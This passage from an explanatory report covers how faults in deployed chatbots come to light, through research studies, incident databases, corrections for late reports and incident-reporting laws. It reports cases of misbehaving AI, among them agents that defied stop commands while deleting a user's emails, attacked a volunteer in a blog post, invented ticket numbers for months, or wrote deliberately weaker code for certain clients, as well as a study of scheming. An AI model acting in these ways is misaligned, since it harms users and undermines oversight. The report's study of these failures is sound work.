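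Even the actual rate is only about one case in 2,800 replies. A person who received ten replies a day would wait nine months, on average, to see one, and might not recognize it. A developer that samples 8,500 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one, but must still recognize it. Outsiders can try the same approach with public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but useful predictions. The researchers left out business accounts, programmers' use of the API and conversations with attached files, so they could have missed faults that occur mainly in those settings.

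### Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike found a fault in the model DeepSeek-R1 that could not be detected from any single answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model in January 2025 for anyone to download. Ten months later, on November 20, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

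The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions differed only in details irrelevant to the task, such as whether the code was for a bank or a hospital, and whether the client was in the United States or Tibet. They sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model. Another model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Compared with a person's grades for 85 of the answers, the automated grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

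Without any such details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so in 27.2%. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

The Tibet figure probably overstates the effect. It rests on 250 answers and appears to be the highest of the 121 results. Even if the details had no effect, the highest result could reach about 25% by chance. The broader pattern is better evidence, since CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked for a website for Uyghurs, and the code had severe security flaws every time. Similar requests for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

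A programmer working for a Tibetan organization would have had little chance of discovering this. Finding a security hole takes skill, and about one program in five had one even when the request didn't mention Tibet. To show that the word "Tibet" made a difference of this size, the programmer would have needed to check roughly 400 programs requested with it and 400 without. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, and users could see those refusals immediately.

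CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code on purpose. Training to follow the Chinese government's positions may instead have given the model negative associations with certain names, which affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike says that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, so its researchers knew which words to try. The same kind of test would miss a word that makes another model write worse code if nobody thought to try that word.

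### What users post on X

Outside researchers cannot read private conversations, but they can collect the ones that users publish. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild* for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They looked for signs of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also counted related behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

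The researchers searched X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI together with a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. The search returned 3.39 million posts. A cheap model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

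Most of the evidence was modest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored the minimum of 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent submitted code to a widely used software project and, after a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of AI or scheming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the increase does not show that models became more inclined to scheme. Several companies released more capable agents during those months, and a user who lets an agent edit files has many more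 chances to see it do something forbidden than one who only chats. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also acknowledge that users may have started posting better evidence.

Shared transcripts can quickly reveal a behavior and prove that it occurs outside the laboratory. Links to conversations on a company's own site are much harder to fake than screenshots, although an apparent deception may still be an ordinary mistake. The researchers found hundreds of incidents that had not reached the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports. But transcripts cannot be used to measure how often a behavior occurs, because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place. Users of X are also more likely than most people to work in technology, and people who use AI at work often cannot publish what they see.

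The search also depended on users realizing that something was wrong. It could find cases where an agent deleted someone's files, but not cases where a programmer accepted insecure code or a reader trusted a misused calculator. In one collected case, Grok gave a user invented ticket numbers and review times for months for edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. The user had nothing to post about until they became suspicious and challenged it.

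## How far the public record can be trusted

Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok are well documented because journalists took an interest in them, so the time it took to discover their problems may not be typical. Public databases of AI incidents cover thousands of other cases, often with much longer delays before discovery. But even a very large database leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

### From the start of the harm to the database

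Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three public databases and merged the duplicate entries, leaving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. They could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of them. Among incidents with both dates, the median delay from the start of the harm to the date the database gives for the incident was 117 days. The middle half of the delays ran from 5 to 485 days, so a quarter of them lasted about 16 months or longer.

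That median covers every kind of AI system, including cars, facial recognition and deepfakes, so it does not show how quickly users discovered problems in chatbots. It measures the time from when someone was first harmed to the listing date. The fault may have been in the product for months before the harm, which would make the figure shorter than the true discovery lag, but users may also have complained long before the listing, which would make it longer. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. When a source gave only the month or year in which the harm began, the researchers used the first day of that period, which lengthens some of the delays.

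The incidents without a start date probably differ from the rest. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. Gradual harms are the hardest to date and probably among the slowest to surface, so the 117-day median may leave out many of the longest delays.

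Developers contribute little to these records. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. This measure is narrow because the filings are written for investors and the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. It also excludes explanations of faults that companies publish on their own websites, as OpenAI did in May 2025. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a looser measure and still found few acknowledgements. Of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 48 had an official response on record. The editors began to tag responses in 2023, and 5.8% of the incidents added since then have one. They can tag only what somebody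 submits, so the true share is probably higher.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The first, *detection*, means that someone can see the harm. Programmers who got less secure code from DeepSeek-R1 usually could not. *Attribution* means recognizing that an AI system was responsible. Sewell Setzer's parents saw for months that he was unwell but did not know about the chatbot. *Recording* means that evidence exists and survives. The Indian complaint about Bing survived only because somebody archived the page.

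The evidence must then reach someone who reports it, a step that Mengesha and colleagues call *disclosure*. Doctors' notes and companies' internal logs seldom reach such a person. *Capture* means that the database picks up the report. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, and 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly after happening to read an article. This helps explain why it lacked hundreds of the incidents in the shared-transcript study.

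The last filter is the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident, which requires an alleged harm or near harm. OpenAI's goblins would not qualify. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category for alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". It also proposed grouping repeated incidents with the same cause under the first one. Grouping them saves the editors work, but a model that misleads thousands of people in the same way may then appear as a single entry.

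If each of the six filters let through half the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would end up in the database. Mengesha and colleagues think an incident is very likely to get through if an American chatbot writes something shocking, the answer spreads on social media and the company issues a statement. They think slow, diffuse harm to people in poor or remote places is unlikely to get through. The filters therefore tend to let through the same faults that users find quickly.

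Mengesha and colleagues' study of self-harm shows how much the databases can miss. They examined how often chatbots encouraged American users who were considering suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, while the others described safety tests or summarized many cases at once. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on how many people use chatbots, the researchers estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

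Those estimates are rough and probably too high. They are based on applying failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones, and on the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Most of these conversations presumably did not end in an injury, so even a complete database of harms would not list them all. But even if the 2025 estimate were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 such conversations, compared with six individual cases in the database.

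The database is also misleading about the trend. Its entries rose sixfold, but the researchers estimate that chatbots failed in about 60% of the relevant conversations in 2024 and only a third in 2025. The number of failures still grew because there were three times as many of these conversations.

Self-driving cars allow a more direct check, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the monthly number of these reports with the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two series were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123), and shifting one of them by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least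 one collision every month. Some mismatch is expected because the official reports include minor collisions and the database also covers other states and driver-assistance systems. Even so, a month without entries in the database is very weak evidence that nothing happened. Chatbot developers file no comparable reports, so nobody can run the same check on chatbots.

### Why slow faults are missing

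Even a database that included every reported fault would lack the ones that take longest to find. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they measure the delay between infection and symptoms. If they learn of an infection only when the person falls ill, their data on recent infections include only people who fell ill quickly, so their estimate of the average delay is too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) distinguishes this bias, right truncation, from right censoring, in which researchers know that a person is infected but symptoms have not yet appeared.

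A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a year ago developers released products with 200 faults. Users find 100 of them within days. Each of the other 100 has the same small chance of being discovered every day, with an average lag of two years, so the lags follow an exponential distribution. After *t* years, users have found 1 − e^(−t/2) of these slow faults, which is about 39% after one year.

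The record now contains about 139 faults, of which 72% are fast, compared with half of all faults. The slow faults in the record have an average lag of about 5.5 months, compared with 24 months for all slow faults, because those with lags of more than a year cannot be in the record yet. The table shows how slowly this bias fades.

| Time since release | Slow faults found | Share of the record that is fast | Average lag of the slow faults found |
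|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39 | 72% | 5.5 months |
| 2 years | 63 | 61% | 10 months |
| 5 years | 92 | 52% | 18.6 months |
| 10 years | 99 | 50% | 23.2 months |

ChatGPT is only four years old, and most known chatbot faults appeared in later versions, so the first two rows are the most relevant. The real bias is probably worse than in the example. Developers release more products every year, so recent faults make up much of the total, and of these, only the ones users found quickly are known. Developers also replace models after a year or two, so users may never discover faults that take longer to find.

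### Correcting for late reports

To correct for late reports, epidemiologists first estimate how long reports take. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) assumes that the delays follow a Weibull distribution and chooses the parameters that make the observed delays most probable. Let g(d) be the probability density of a delay of d days, and G(T) the probability that a delay is no longer than T days. In the standard correction, a case that occurred T days ago and reached the record after d days contributes g(d)/G(T) to the calculation instead of g(d), because nobody could yet have observed a delay longer than T days.

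The next step, called nowcasting, is to estimate how many reports of recent cases have yet to arrive. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) explains that the raw count for recent days is too low without this correction. The simplest method estimates the total by dividing the count so far by the share of reports that should have arrived by now.

Abraham and colleagues applied the approach to AI incidents. For self-driving cars, they used a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. With their parameters (μ = 2.84 and σ = 2.59, for delays in days), half of the incidents are recorded within about 17 days and 59% within 30 days, but 12% take more than a year. If the database lists six incidents that happened 30 days ago, the true number is probably about ten (6 ÷ 0.59). The average delay for self-driving cars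 was 170 days, whereas the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, so a single correction for all AI incidents would be badly wrong for both.

Chatbot faults are harder to correct for because few have reliable dates. In the example above, an average lag of 5.5 months among the 39 known slow faults implies a true average of 24 months if the lags are exponentially distributed. But with so few faults, chance could easily move the observed average by half a month. An observed average of 5 months would imply a true average of about one year, while 6 months would make the estimate infinite. A year of data therefore cannot show whether faults take a year or decades to find.

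The method also assumes that every case is eventually reported, so its estimate of late reports leaves out faults that are never reported. Some invented citations that no judge or opponent caught in 2023 will probably never be caught, and no model of reporting delays would count them.

### The case for learning from deployment

Developers often argue that they need to release a model to find its faults. Microsoft's executives said so about Bing in 2023, and OpenAI made a similar argument after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote that its "evals", or pre-release tests, "won't catch everything" and that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users." It limited this argument to subtle or emerging problems, such as changes in tone, and said that it tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it knows about.

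The argument justifies an early release only if real use exposes faults that tests miss, users notice them soon, and the developer corrects them before they do much damage.

There is good evidence that real use exposes faults that tests miss. Microsoft had tested Bing for months, but users still found its hostility within a week. People also use chatbots in ways that developers did not expect. OpenAI wrote that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago", and tests designed before that change were unlikely to cover it. But some faults can be found without a full release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the launch that the new GPT-4o was slightly off. OpenAI has since shown that replaying old conversations with a new model can predict some of its faults.

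Having many users helps expose a fault only if some of them can recognize it. If one conversation in a million leads a user to report the fault, a chatbot with a million conversations a day has a 63% chance of getting a report on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. If no user can recognize the fault, even a billion conversations will produce no reports. Bing's hostility was close to the first case, and DeepSeek-R1's insecure code was close to the second. Even a clear report achieves little if nobody acts on it, as with the Indian complaint about Bing.

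Developers acted within days on some embarrassing faults, including Grok's praise of Hitler and GPT-4o's flattery. But X took more than eight months after the first press report to stop the Grok account from undressing women in photographs, and OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o update with an earlier version that users had also found too flattering. The stakes were not always low, since hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released that update, and it took months or years for the public to learn of several deaths that families blame on chatbots.

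The main objection to the public record as evidence is that it includes only the faults someone discovered. Defenders of early release can cite many faults that users found within days, but the record could look the same whether users had found nearly all the faults or one in ten. It shows that learning from deployment sometimes works, but not how often.

The best defense of using deployment to find faults is that every other method, including laboratory testing, also leaves no record of the faults it misses. A developer that keeps a model unreleased doesn't learn how the public would use it. To be justified, deployment only has to reveal enough additional faults to outweigh the harm it causes. Serious faults also tend to leave some trace eventually, in lawsuits, hospital records or statistics, even if no user complains.

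This reply is persuasive, but it is a better argument for a gradual release with careful measurement than for an immediate release to hundreds of millions of people. The measurement matters as much as the size of the release, since the results of OpenAI's small trial of the flattering model only encouraged the company to release it.

Developers could also estimate how many faults remain undiscovered by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do to count wild animals. Suppose users report 60 faults in a model, and auditors who have not seen those reports find 40, including 20 that users also found. The auditors found a third of the users' faults, so they probably found about a third of all faults. That puts the total at 120, of which 40 are still unknown. If users and auditors tend to miss the same kinds of fault, however, the true total is higher.

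### What reporting deadlines would add

Laws that require developers to report incidents could add cases that journalists miss. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the revised text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed that revision on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table compares both laws with the EU's AI Act, using the EU deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

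| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death, 2 days for widespread violations of fundamental rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The provider becomes aware of the incident and finds that its system caused it or probably did |

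In all three places, the start of the reporting period depends on what the company knows. A deadline can therefore shorten the time between a company's discovery of a fault and its report to the government, but it does not help anyone discover the fault sooner. If a company never investigates complaints, the period may never begin. New York's rule is stricter because the 72 hours can begin once the company has the relevant facts, even if it has not yet drawn a conclusion from them.

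The state laws would cover few of the chatbot faults that users have discovered. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only to "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control over a model or from unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also include disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Bing's threats, invented citations and GPT-4o's flattery all fall outside this definition. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot probably does too, unless a court regards it as a loss of control.

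A death can count as a serious incident under the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, but most general chatbots are not in that category. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues object that the EU's definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and that the authorities have no duty to publish the reports.

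The public will also see little of what the American states collect. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests and provide only for yearly summaries without names. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, under Section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, and New York's is due a year later. Each report must give the date of the incident, so the states could publish the typical delay without identifying any company, but neither law requires them to.

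Both states will also accept reports from the public, which gives users somewhere to complain besides the developer's support forum. The laws require the agencies to review reports from developers but only allow them to review those from the public.
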